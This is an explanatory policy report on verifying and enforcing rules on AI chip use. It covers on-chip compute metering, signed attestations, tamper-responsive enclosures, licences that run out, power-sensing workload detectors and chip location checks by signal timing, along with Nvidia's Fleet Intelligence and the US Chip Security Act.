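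The guarantee processor signs its reports with a private key that never leaves the device. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a signed report, called an attestation, came from that device unaltered. In theory, a developer could prove the same things with cryptographic software alone, but according to IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, this would take far too much computation for AI.

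Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic regulation, where cloud providers mostly cooperate, and guarantee processors for international agreements, where an owner may be a hostile government.

### One training run, from count to report

Take the earlier example of a developer who trains on 20,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Suppose that each chip has a guarantee processor and that a regulator wants to know whether the model passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Nobody has built such a system at this scale, but Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe most of the parts. The report could reach the regulator as follows:

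1. The developer lists the device number of every chip in the run and the connections between them.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the chips that will receive its data. It can use a stored table or ask an outside authority, which would then know the layout of the cluster before training began.
3. Each processor creates a temporary key, shares it with the approved chips and encrypts everything its own chip sends. Chips that are not on the list cannot read the data, so they cannot secretly join the run.
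4. During training, each processor counts its chip's operations. After 90 days each count is about 6.2 × 10²¹.
5. The processors combine their counts, leaving out duplicated work, and reach a total of about 1.2 × 10²⁶.
6. One processor signs a certificate that the model took more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer sends it to the regulator, who checks the signature.

The regulator finds out that the model is above the threshold. The developer keeps the exact total private, along with the training data, the code and the model itself.

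A developer might save a half-trained model and finish training it on other chips. To carry the count over to the new cluster, the devices could attach a signed record to the model's parameters, but the new cluster would need the same devices.

A certificate for one model also does not rule out a second, secret one. To rule that out, the company has to account for the rest of its chips' time, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls "compute accounting". The 20,000 chips have 43.2 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If signed reports cover 98% of those hours, 864,000 are unaccounted for. Even at full 8-bit speed, the chips could perform only 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, too few to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The regulator would still need a chip registry to know that the company had no more than 20,000 chips.

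All of this depends on an accurate count. A guarantee processor could compare several sources, such as the chip's own counters, memory, network traffic and power use, so that anyone cheating would have to falsify all of them consistently. It could also redo a sample of the work. A Blackwell chip has 192 main processing units, so a guarantee processor with 1/192 of the chip's computing power could continuously check one of them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's traffic would take computing power equal to about 0.5% of the chip's own for its connection to the wider network, and about 3% for its fast links to nearby chips.

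### The enclosure around the chip

A signature can be trusted only as far as the enclosure protects the key. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has tried to open it, which is enough for checking how the owner used the chip in the past. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects the attempt and erases the secret keys, and it can also disable the chip permanently. Guarantees about future use need a tamper-responsive enclosure, because otherwise an owner could openly break the seal and keep using the chip.

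The enclosure can surround one chip, a server, a rack or an entire data centre. Larger enclosures are probably quicker to introduce because they do not have to fit tightly around each chip. But owners cannot easily open them for repairs, and a single breach exposes more chips. A factory-built modular unit might make a convenient enclosure, since the manufacturer could fit the seals and sensors before delivery. The cooling system also has to carry heat out through the enclosure without leaving an opening for tools, and a single Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts.

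Similar protection has existed for decades on the small processors that guard cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne reported in April 2025 that four such devices on the market had the highest rating under the US government's security standard, and that nobody had publicly broken them. Even so, they think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures now available. They do not know how much this would cost per device, which matters because anyone hiding a large training run would have to do it thousands of times.

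### Licences that run out

Metering only produces reports, while a licence scheme also stops a chip from working properly unless an authority keeps renewing its permission. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes how this could work. The chip generates a single-use random number, which the owner sends to the authority. The authority signs a licence valid only for that number. The chip checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance, which runs down as the chip works. The design relies on withholding permission because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place.

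Researchers call this offline licensing because the chip does not need a constant internet connection. In the embedded design, thousands of small circuits across the chip each check for permission. Ansari reports that each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use at most 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. In a version from RAND, a chip whose licence had expired would drop to 1% of its normal performance, so 20,000 such chips would do the work of 200 normal ones.

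Licences could fill the gap in the US remote-access rule, since the authority could refuse to renew the licence of a data centre that had taken on a Chinese customer. The chips would keep working until the old licence ran out, so a unit of 576 H100s with a 90-day licence could still perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations at 8 bits and 40% utilisation. A one-week licence would limit it to 2.8 × 10²³. Shorter licences would reduce the possible misuse, but with one-week licences, owners would rely on the authority to respond to renewal requests every week.

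*Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, points out that whoever holds the key used to sign the licences is in effect the governing authority. A regulator could hold it alone, or several parties could each hold part of it.

### Limits on which chips may work together

Another approach is to limit the size of the cluster. In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed a "Fixed Set", in which chips could exchange data at full speed only within an approved group, or pod, and would have much slower connections to everything else. The regulator would not need to measure the work or read any reports, because the pod's size would limit how much computing it could do. A pod of 128 H100s, for instance, would perform about 7.9 × 10²³ operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold.

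The speed limit is hard to choose. One proposal, from a US government consultation, was to cap data leaving the pod at 1 gigabyte per second. That now looks much too high. In the Covenant-72B run, each contributor had to download about 38 gigabytes of updates every 20 minutes, which would take 38 seconds at that limit.

Scher and Thiergart favour a much lower limit, which would let a pod send text to users but not exchange training updates efficiently. Text would fit within such a limit, since even a million words a second come to only a few megabytes. They think inspectors with physical access could impose it by slightly modifying existing equipment. But a low limit would also hamper scientific computing that needs many chips, and Ansari found no published analysis of which limit would stop the largest training runs and still allow such work.

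### Where the security could fail

All of these designs have to keep working even if the chip's owner tries to defeat them. The security features in today's AI chips mainly protect cloud customers from each other and from intruders, rather than guarding against the person who has the chip.

The weaknesses fall into four broad classes: flaws in software or firmware, physical tampering, theft of secret keys, and sabotage of the design or supply chain. Researchers have repeatedly broken into the protected areas of ordinary processors, so Monfared and colleagues are reluctant to rely on similar features in AI chips.

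How much this matters depends on who the adversary is. Ansari expects companies mostly to look for software flaws, which chip designers can largely prevent with current techniques. Well-funded groups could tamper with some of their chips. A state could take a chip apart in a specialised laboratory but would find it hard to do this to thousands of chips. Sabotage during manufacture is more dangerous because it could affect an entire production run.

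Ansari therefore thinks that tamper evidence is good enough, as it is for the international inspectors who monitor nuclear material. They expect seals only to show whether someone has broken them. If an owner had tampered with 5% of a large stock of chips, inspectors who examined 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that had been altered, provided the tampering left visible marks. But they would first need to know where all the chips were, so a country with chips in many small, unregistered sites could defeat this kind of check.

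### What is ready and what is not

Ansari's review covers 20 mechanisms in all and rates each on a four-point scale. A mechanism is deployable now if products or working prototypes exist. It is near-term if it needs engineering but no basic research. It requires research and development if it is plausible but nobody has a working prototype, and it is speculative if it is only a concept. Eight of the ratings give a good idea of the pattern:

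| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing and hardware records | Deployable now |
| Physical inspection | Deployable now |
| Limits on cluster size that use outside network equipment | Near-term |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Signed reports from a guarantee processor | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Networking limits built into the chip | Speculative |
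| Joint approval of training runs by several governments | Speculative |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms most important to a treaty are the least mature. A domestic regulator can manage with cloud providers' records and customer checks, but countries that distrust each other would want metering, guarantee processors and possibly off-switches, none of which is ready. The main exception is physical inspection, which is equally important and already available.

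These ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature, and chip companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private. But *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), which proposes a hardware design for slowing a chip when necessary, also describes most enforcement mechanisms as policy proposals that engineers could not yet build from.

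### The years before most chips carry the feature

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years of serious work to make such mechanisms secure. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take another 4 years for enough of the chips in use to have them. If the companies began in December 2026, the process would end between mid-2032 and late 2034. By Ansari's own rough estimate, the concentration of chipmaking that would let a few governments impose the mechanisms could disappear by about 2032 or last until about 2036.

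Petrie and Aarne reached a similar range by a different method. They allow 1 to 4 years to add the hardware to every leading chip design, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

Chips sold in the meantime would not have the feature. If the world's stock keeps doubling every nine months, it will be 4 times today's size after 18 months and about 40 times after 4 years. If every new chip carried the feature from then on and the stock kept doubling at that rate, equipped chips would make up 95% of the total about 3.2 years later. With slower growth, this would take longer. The remaining 5% would still be older chips without the feature.

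AI chips could still be used to cause harm after the leading developers stop using them, because training a model to a given ability takes less compute each year. If the compute needed falls by two-thirds a year, the same ability will take about 1/420 as much after five and a half years.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes a firmware update that would add a simple form of offline licensing to chips already sold. This might be possible within a year if the chips have certain fairly common security features. But the update would need the chip designer's help, and Rahman notes that many types of chip already in use lack the firmware it would depend on.

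Another option is to attach a guarantee processor to an existing server, perhaps by replacing the card that connects it to the network. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version of this in less than two years. Owners who did not want to be monitored would be unlikely to volunteer for either change, so these changes would mostly help with chips that governments can already find.

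### Checking from outside the chip

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways, or "layers", to check how a country uses its AI chips. Only one of them relies on features inside the chip.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their activity for confidential analysis | Security is unproven, and some chips may need replacing |
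| Network taps | Devices compare data passing between chips with the work the owner declared | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Sensors measure power, for example, and trusted computers re-run samples of the declared work | Needs secure computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Few may know, and they may be loyal |
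| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies spy on each other's projects | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The last three layers could start with relatively little preparation, while the technical ones need years of research. Baker and colleagues think that any of the six layers, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so a flaw in one would not ruin the whole system. But they consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A single modular unit would be too small to count, but a large run spread over many units would be included.

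The sensor layer has made progress in 2026. In November, Kimpson (2026) described a working monitor that needs no access to the chip's software in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. Kimpson clamped a sensor around the supply cable of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The detector was trained only on the declared work, inference and idling, and flagged everything else.

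The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, even though Kimpson had disguised some of the training in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 short episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

These are impressive results for a single chip running a small model of 168 million parameters. At the same rate, a unit of 576 chips would produce about 65 false alarms an hour, and a cluster of 20,000 would produce more than 2,000. But one false alarm is too few to establish a rate. A verifier could also choose to respond only when many chips triggered alarms together, as they would in a large training run, though nobody knows yet how well that would work.

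The method also depends on an honest recording of the declared work, which the verifier has to make on the owner's hardware. Kimpson found that a corrupted recording could make the monitor miss hidden training without raising false alarms that would reveal the problem. Running known training as a test would expose only some of these failures. The experiment also did not include an owner who adjusted the disguises to beat the detector.

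Two other studies from 2026, which Kimpson reviews, trained detectors on labelled examples of AI training and other work. The detectors were right 97% and 98% of the time in ordinary conditions, but the second study's detection rate fell to 43% against one disguise its detector had not seen. Teaching detectors to recognise permitted work therefore seems more promising than trying to anticipate every way of hiding training.

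Monfared and colleagues tested another approach, sending a chip puzzles and timing its answers. A chip responds more slowly if it is busy with other work or has filled its memory with something else. They regard the delays as useful clues but not proof. Work on network taps is at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that would record all traffic entering and leaving a cluster, so that a verifier could later check it against the owner's declarations.

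### Surveillance, foreign control and cost

A device that can read everything going into and out of a chip could be used for spying. Its designers reply that the device does the checking internally and only has to send out the signed result. CNAS rejects secret monitoring and would instead have users make verifiable claims about their work. Buyers could inspect the published design, and Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips.

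This answer is good only as long as the rules stay the same, and the devices would accept updates that could make them disclose more. Petrie and colleagues would let different groups control the updates, from the chip's owner alone to a group of states. An owner with no say over updates would have much less reason to trust the device.

Foreign control is a more serious objection. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, so if the US government held the licensing key, it could shut down data centres in other countries by refusing to renew their licences. Few governments would willingly accept that, and some would buy Chinese chips instead.

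The FlexHEG designers' main answer is to share the key, so that a licence or a new rule would need approval from all or most of a named group of governments. They would also make it impossible to trigger the tamper response remotely. According to Ansari, nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail, and the designers doubt that fully automatic enforcement is feasible, partly because countries would see it as violating their sovereignty.

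Leaving out the off-switch would be easier. A government that wants to know how much compute another country is using needs only the meter, and a country that accepted metering could keep full control of its chips. Baker and colleagues likewise urge caution about verification tools that can also enforce rules. But a meter cannot stop a violation, so other governments would have to respond by diplomatic or economic means.

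The cost is hard to judge because nobody has produced these devices in large numbers. As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne suggest that a cost increase of 1–2% would be tolerable in typical cases, and 5% if regulations required it. For a gigawatt of IT power, which Epoch AI estimates costs $38 billion, 1–2% would be $380–760 million. These figures are targets, not measured costs, and they leave out the work that owners would lose whenever a false alarm stopped a training run. CNAS proposes that the US government give chip designers better access to export markets if they add the features. That would cost taxpayers little, and the extra sales could help designers offset the cost of the hardware.

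## Whether chips can reliably report where they are

Location is the easiest thing to get an AI chip to report, and the closest to becoming a legal requirement. Recent Nvidia chips can already sign messages, which is enough for a rough location check, whereas metering and off-switches need hardware that nobody has built at scale. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that many of its foreign customers would have to use software that helps verify where their chips are. By 4 December the US Congress was close to passing a bill that would require location verification for exported chips. Location checks can often show that a working chip is outside China, but they are much worse at showing which building it is in.

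### How a delay limits the distance

The usual method is to time a signal. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* includes an explanation by Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that supports location checks. The test works as follows:

1. A trusted computer at a known place, or "landmark server", sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
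2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that this particular chip replied, and because the number was random, the chip's owner could not have prepared the reply in advance.
4. The server calculates the greatest distance that the signal could have travelled.

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

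Light travels about 300 km per millisecond through empty space and about 200 km per millisecond through optical fibre. If a server receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server if the signal went by fibre. The owner might use faster radio links, so a safer limit is 1,500 km, the distance light travels through empty space in 5 milliseconds.

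| Round-trip time | Maximum distance through fibre | Maximum distance at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km |
| 4 milliseconds | 400 km | 600 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 25 milliseconds | 2,500 km | 3,750 km |

Suppose the server is in Singapore. The island of Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is almost 2,000 km away, so a reply within 13 milliseconds rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland. A data centre in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, could reply in 3 milliseconds over a straight fibre, which leaves 10 milliseconds for cable detours, congestion and processing on the chip. A smuggled chip in Shanghai, 3,800 km away, would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply.

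An owner can make a chip look further away than it is by delaying its reply. But no signal can travel faster than light, so a smuggler cannot make a chip in Shanghai seem to be in Malaysia by changing the timing. The test can therefore prove that a chip is near a server, but not that it is far away, because a slow reply might come from Shanghai or from a congested connection in Kuala Lumpur. Congestion only adds delay, so the server can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest reply. Using several servers narrows the area further, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

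The time a chip takes to sign its reply also adds to the distance the server calculates. If signing took 10 milliseconds, the data centre in Kuala Lumpur would have almost no margin left. The server could subtract a standard signing time, but this is safe only if the owner cannot make the chip sign faster.

A chip's location is harder to prove near a border. Hanoi is only about 130 km from China, so a server there could rule out China only if the chip signed and returned its reply in well under a millisecond. Some honest owners could not prove that their chips were in Vietnam, however good their equipment.

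Satellite positioning would be more precise, but AI chips have no receivers, and the faint signals rarely reach metal racks deep inside a building. An owner could also feed a receiver fake signals. Nvidia's system instead uses software and a digital certificate that the company puts in each data-centre chip during manufacture, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), a Vietnamese report based on an article in The Register.

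The test depends on the chip's key staying secret, because anyone who copied the key could have a different machine answer in the chip's place. Physical access to the chip therefore weakens the test, as it does metering.

### What Nvidia's software collects

Nvidia's tool is called Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional service that customers would install themselves, mainly to keep their chips running well. It became generally available on 11 May 2026. According to the launch post, a small program, or "agent", runs on each server and sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. The agent cannot change the server's settings, and its source code is public so that customers can check what it sends. The service is free.

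According to Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*, the agent identifies each machine by its name, its public and private IP addresses and the serial number of every GPU. It also records power use, temperature, memory use, errors, traffic between chips and the share of time each type of arithmetic circuit is busy. The circuit readings could help a regulator estimate utilisation, though Nvidia offers them for maintenance and planning.

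The list includes neither a chip's location nor a signal delay. But PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing a December 2025 Reuters report, says the software estimates location from the delay between a chip and Nvidia's servers. The estimate was expected to be about as accurate as locating a computer by its internet address. Wccftech reported that the software would identify the country a chip is in.

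These accounts may both be right, because Nvidia's servers could time the replies without the agent recording anything. But if the location comes from the internet address, it is weak evidence. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads*, an expired proposal for an internet standard, warns that people can easily fake such locations by sending their traffic through a computer elsewhere. A smuggler in Shanghai could do that but could not fake a short delay. Nvidia could clear this up by publishing the method and its error rate.

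Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence offers attestation of a chip's identity and configuration for only two recent generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which it checks daily or on demand. It can monitor the H100 and other Hopper chips but does not offer attestation for them. This limit seems to come from Fleet Intelligence itself, since Grunewald's account in Transformer includes a demonstration of location verification on an H100. Nvidia has since added some chips from the older Ampere generation and the Ada Lovelace generation, according to its *Fleet Intelligence* release notes.

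The release notes also list ordinary software faults. An early version reported duplicate serial numbers for some Blackwell chips, and another sent no initial information about a server if one of its GPUs was not visible. Nvidia fixed both, but an auditor relying on the data at the time could have mistaken either fault for missing chips.

### Who receives the data

Press accounts differ on whether a chip's location data goes to Nvidia, its customers or the US government. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia can verify locations during inspections by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office. CafeF says BIS can check them too. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, says Nvidia does not automatically receive location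 data from every customer who uses the software.

According to the technical documents, the agent sends its readings, including the public internet address, to Nvidia's cloud service, so Nvidia has at least a clue to each machine's location. For audits, the documents describe the customer downloading an inventory report and giving it to the auditor. They describe no automatic feed to BIS.

Nvidia's *Reports* explains how an auditor can check Nvidia's digital signature on a Fleet Intelligence report. A valid signature proves that Fleet Intelligence produced the file and that nobody has changed it since. But the customer can filter a report by date, site grouping or tag before downloading it, so a report with a valid signature could still leave out half the customer's chips. An auditor therefore needs the number of chips the customer bought, and their serial numbers, from sales records or a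 chip registry.

### The new rule for foreign neoclouds

Nvidia began to make the software compulsory in stages. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that cloud providers in South-East Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

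Nvidia made the announcement three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions about smuggling at a Senate hearing. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how audits would verify a chip's location. TechRadar found no stated penalties either. Nvidia could presumably refuse to supply a neocloud that did not comply, a serious threat while its chips are scarce.

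Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers "over 100,000" data-centre GPUs. That is about 0.5% of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the largest designers had shipped by the end of 2025, and 1.4% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. Nvidia's own cloud fleet is larger, with hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

The share of neoclouds' chips is harder to estimate. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Stocks Jump Overnight On Nvidia's Blowout Q2* reports that Nvidia expects its neocloud partners, including American ones, to have 8 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026. At about 2.1 kilowatts per GPU, the ratio in LG CNS's AI Box, the 100,000 GPUs now covered would use 0.21 gigawatts, less than 3% of that capacity. If half the 8 gigawatts were outside the United States, full compliance with the new rule would bring in about 1.9 million GPUs,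 19 times the present coverage. The rule could therefore greatly increase coverage, but most of the chips it is meant for are probably not enrolled yet.

### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The Senate version, by the Republican Tom Cotton, would have given companies six months to add location verification to advanced chips subject to export controls, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*. It would also have required exporters to tell BIS if anyone diverted or tampered with their chips. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, sponsored the House version, and its supporters included Bill Foster, a Democrat who once designed computer chips.

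The requirement soon became looser. In July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) let exporters rely on periodic site inspections, certificates from an American company that kept secure control of the chips, or signals ("pings") from a landmark server. The Commerce Department could also approve other methods. In August, an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2025) extended the deadline to a year.

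The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. In June, Huizenga (2026) proposed a version that would begin with a government assessment of possible security mechanisms, to be added to the annual defence bill. Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reproduces a July news report that the Act and two other chip bills would go into the Senate's defence bill. All three were in the Senate text by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

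Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, removed the last obstacle in the negotiations between the two chambers on 3 December by agreeing to include the bills with minimal changes, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. House and Senate leaders had already approved. The Act is not yet law, because both chambers must still pass the final defence bill and the president must sign it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

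In mid-November Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) still described inspections, company statements and pings as options. If the law's final wording keeps all three, an exporter could comply without any chip ever reporting its location.

### Why supporters prefer pings to paperwork

Recent smuggling cases show how inspections can fail. US prosecutors accuse people associated with the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion of Nvidia-powered servers to China. According to Tom's Hardware, the alleged scheme used false paperwork and dummy server shells, and moved the real machines on after inspections. An empty shell might pass a hurried inspection, but it has no chip to sign a reply to a landmark server.

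*NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, from the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET, describes another case, in which Bloomberg found Blackwell hardware at a data centre in Shanghai. The manufacturer Gigabyte confirmed that the servers had originally gone to a customer in Malaysia. Regular pings from Singapore would probably have revealed the move earlier, because the chips would have stopped responding or responded too slowly.

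John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argues that the Chip Security Act would protect American industry and national security. His committee had concluded that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used restricted Nvidia chips. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that he also said location verification fits President Trump's AI Action Plan.

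Foster adds that Nvidia privately agrees the method would work. In an MIT Technology Review interview relayed by Newsroom America, he recalled Nvidia's representatives responding, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed the story. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, had called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

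Foster sponsors the bill, so his recollection alone is not strong evidence. But "infeasible" is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's decision eight months later to require a location tool for foreign neoclouds. "Untested" is fairer, since no one has published results from a large trial. The sponsors also concede, in a March 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Tom Cotton, that "no tool is foolproof".

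Pings may also be the cheapest option. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, reached that conclusion in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). That seems plausible, because a server can contact thousands of chips in less time than an inspector would take to travel to one site.

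### The dispute over backdoors and lost customers

Opponents worry that a feature for locating chips would give attackers a way to break into them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location verification could make American chips, and the systems of allies who rely on them, less secure. Any extra software that answers messages from outside could contain flaws. A database showing where every advanced chip is would also be valuable to thieves and foreign militaries.

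Nvidia made a broader objection in 2025 under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely. China questioned the company about such features the same year, and Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* reports that Nvidia has denied the allegations.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that supporters do not want these features either. It quotes a clause stating that nobody may read the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing (which stops a device from working outside a permitted area). The fund calls this a ban, but as worded, the clause only limits what the Act itself requires. It would not stop a company from adding a kill switch or a later Congress from demanding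 one.

Congress may well consider going further. Foster was proposing in 2025 to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Infobae reports that he plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify its licence before connecting. Foreign buyers therefore have some reason to see location checks as a first step towards American control of their data centres, even though the present bill gives nobody the power to switch off a chip.

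The security risk of a simple ping looks manageable. The landmark server needs only a signed random number and the time it took to arrive, and Nvidia could publish the code so that buyers could confirm that the chip sends nothing else. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including how hard each chip is working, so a customer who objects to surveillance has more reason to complain about Nvidia's own requirement than about a well-designed ping.

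The commercial objection is that buyers will go elsewhere. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, compares the chip bills with a law he voted for in 1998 that put satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts. He warns that Huawei's AI chip shipments in China are already growing quickly, reaching 572,000 in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

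The satellite comparison is a useful warning about heavy licensing, but it applies better to the three bills together than to a location check, which would not stop a lawful sale. The Huawei figures are for China, where Nvidia's data-centre sales are close to zero, so they are weak evidence of how a buyer in Malaysia or South Korea would react. Compliance will cost money, as The Standard notes, though Nvidia has already accepted some of that cost by imposing its own rule.

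### What a location report leaves out

A chip can report its location only when it is switched on and connected. It sends no reports if it is stored in a warehouse, broken, kept off the internet for security or unplugged by a smuggler. Fleet Intelligence shows when each machine last made contact, so an auditor can tell when to start asking questions but not where to look. A rule therefore has to set how long a chip may go without reporting before its owner must explain. With a limit of one week, a smuggler would have about that long to move the chips before anyone noticed.

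A chip's location also does not show who is using it, which is why the United States has separate rules on remote access. A signed reply does not show whether the chip is training a model or answering customers' questions, so a government that wants to enforce a compute threshold still needs metering or a cloud provider's records.

Some chips will never receive a ping. The Act covers exports, so it would not apply to a cluster that stays in the United States. It also would not cover Huawei's chips or, unless the final text applies retroactively, chips that left the country before the rules began. Nvidia's requirement does not cover foreign companies that buy chips for their own use.

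### How well it suits many small sites

Pings work equally well for large and small buildings because each chip replies separately. If a developer scattered 1,000 modular units with 576 GPUs each, the server would receive 576,000 replies. Even at a kilobyte per exchange, contacting 20 million chips would take only 20 gigabytes of data. Pinging is therefore a far more practical way to count a country's working chips than searching satellite images for containers.

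Timing a signal's round trip is much less useful for finding the containers. If an owner moved a container 50 km, the round trip through fibre would change by at most half a millisecond, which ordinary network variation could easily hide. The regulator would know that 576 chips were still in the region but would need a register to find their address. Internet addresses might suggest which machines are together, but a company can send traffic from several sites through one connection.

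Small sites may also have slower connections. Busan, where LG CNS plans its campus of modular units, is about 600 km from the nearest point on the Chinese mainland. A server in Busan would need to receive a chip's reply within 4 milliseconds to be certain that the chip was not in China. A large data centre with a direct fibre link should meet that limit if the chip signs its reply quickly, but a container behind a factory might not if it uses an ordinary business connection.

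Nvidia's rule and the Act also miss the owners who are hardest to find by other means. Nvidia's rule would not cover a factory in Busan that owned a single container, because the factory would not be a neocloud, and the Act would not cover a similar unit in Texas, because it would not be an export. To track small sites in general, a government would have to extend the duty to every owner of advanced chips.

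Location checks could help much sooner with the random survey of servers proposed above. Investigators could have the chips in each sampled server reply to a nearby landmark server, then visit the servers whose chips did not reply or replied too slowly, along with a few of the rest. They would still need the owner's records to determine each site's size, but would waste less time looking in the wrong country.

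### Testing the method on real sites

Nvidia could begin with the chips that already run Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia knows where some of these chips are because it inspects customers' sites after delivery. It could ping those chips daily for three months and publish how often the fastest reply ruled out every restricted country, with separate results for large campuses and sites below 5 megawatts. This would show how well the method works for honest owners.

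Officials have to follow up when a chip fails to prove its location, even if its owner has done nothing wrong. If 1% of chips failed this way each week, a system covering 100,000 chips would produce 1,000 cases a week, and one covering 20 million would produce 200,000. Many of these failures would share a cause, such as a broken connection at one data centre, so the number of sites with failures is a better guide to the workload than the number of chips that fail.

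A harder trial would test whether the method catches cheats. The Commerce Department could move 300 servers from approved sites in South-East Asia to friendly countries at least as far away as China, without telling the people who run the checks. If none of the 300 passed as still in place, the true rate of missed moves would probably be below 1%. That estimate would mean little unless the servers went in many small shipments and were on different networks.

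Those odds apply only to smugglers who move the chips without trying to fake their location. A separate team of security experts should spend several months trying to make some of the chips appear in the wrong place. One success would matter more than hundreds of failures, because a trick that works on one chip may work on every chip of the same model. If the experts succeeded, regulators could still use pings to decide which sites to inspect first, but they could not accept a correct reply in place of an inspection.
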